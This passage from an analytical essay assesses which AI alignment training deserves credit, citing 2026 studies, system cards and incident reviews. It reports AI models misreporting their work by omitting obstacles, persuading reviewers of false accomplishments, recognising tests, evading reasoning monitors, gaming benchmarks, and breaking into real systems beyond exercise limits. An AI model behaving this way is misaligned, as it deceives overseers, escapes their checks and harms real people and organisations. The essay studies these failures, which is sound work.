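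In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, while largely preserving a model's general ability. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods reduced the targeted problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

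General ability stayed roughly constant, so extra capability is unlikely to explain these gains. The gains are also some of the better evidence that training on measurable problems can transfer, at least to problems that are not very different. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already have public benchmarks and contrast those problems with harder-to-supervise tasks such as scalable oversight.

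The study also weakens headcount as a measure of investment. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. A company could soon use such agents to fix many of its known problems with very few staff, so a small behaviour-training team would no longer imply that the company was neglecting the work.

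The warning from 2024 is still useful but incomplete. Ren and colleagues compared chat models that mostly couldn't tell whether they were being tested or used by a customer. A benchmark whose scores didn't correlate with capability in 2024 might correlate strongly today if more capable models are better at recognising it. Companies can also train directly on a benchmark. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game them.

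### Released models in 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in 2026 as its most aligned model. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in products, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

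Something clearly improved, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model trained directly on that failure would also score zero. In Anthropic's experiments, that kind of training produced near-zero scores but changed little elsewhere. The result would be more convincing if tests unrelated to the incident also showed improvement.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they were more likely to leave out obstacles when describing their work. For example, a model might finish a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the models' testing, calls this problem "Blocker Deception" and has a separate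 page on it.

A person who relies on an AI's account of its own work may find this more troubling than an occasional rude answer. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI's latest models. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described AI systems that played down problems and sometimes convinced reviewers they had accomplished things they hadn't.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. This changed the product around the model and involved no training. It should help Codex customers, but it wouldn't automatically help someone who used the model without those instructions.

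However, the system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and it adjusted what the models would refuse. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. He is probably right about the tests, since a model that scores the same as its predecessor while recognising more of the evaluations may well behave somewhat worse when nobody is testing it.

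The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

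Four more incidents came from exercises that another organisation had built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access, and it broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The rate of four in 481 million isn't comparable with 9 in 43, because most of the transcripts came from work in which the model had little opportunity to attack anybody.

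In all these exercises the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. The exercises are therefore unusually informative about training, because no classifier could step in and the model's own restraint was the main remaining check. They are less informative about motives, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may think its target isn't real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents reflected a misconfiguration and not misaligned goals.

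In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Unlike Anthropic, the reviewers based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

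METR described its review as fairly lightweight because it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. METR said that Anthropic made no redactions and that the review's conclusions hadn't changed.

A company that cites low risk as a return on its alignment investment would be overstating this evidence. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each stronger model removes some of that safety, and alignment training will have to replace it. The outside experts at METR read Anthropic's own evidence and weren't prepared to rely on it, but their judgment doesn't show that the training failed.

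### Which behaviour training earns credit

These results bear on whether the work should be called alignment, not on how much a company has spent, and they favour some kinds of behaviour training over others.

Training that teaches a model why some actions are better than others has the best claim to count as alignment investment. In experiments with proper comparisons, it improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training. The main reservation is that most of the evidence comes from one company's models and tests. Varied safety training that includes tools and realistic work also deserves credit, because in two sets of experiments at Anthropic it improved behaviour in settings where chat-only training hadn't.

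Training against deception, of the kind OpenAI and Apollo tested, deserves partial credit. A thirtyfold reduction is too large to ignore, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if the model had strong evidence that it was unobserved. Refusal training in chat deserves credit for its intended purpose of stopping customers from getting dangerous help, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the same model will behave well when it has tools and a long task.

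Training on a company's own alignment tests deserves the least credit as alignment investment. Kutasov and colleagues point out that it can be sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known jailbreak. For a broad fault it may do harm, because the company loses a way to detect the problem while most of it remains. Tuning a model to win approval deserves no credit by itself, and others may have to undo it.

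The same trainer could write practice temptations one month and advice conversations the next, so an outsider couldn't tell these categories apart from staff lists or job advertisements. Three facts about each project would be more informative: what the company trained the model on, which tests it kept out of training, and how the model did on those tests compared with a version that hadn't had the training. Kutasov and colleagues published all three for the advice conversations, which came to 3 million tokens of training data, and the results fit in one row of a table.
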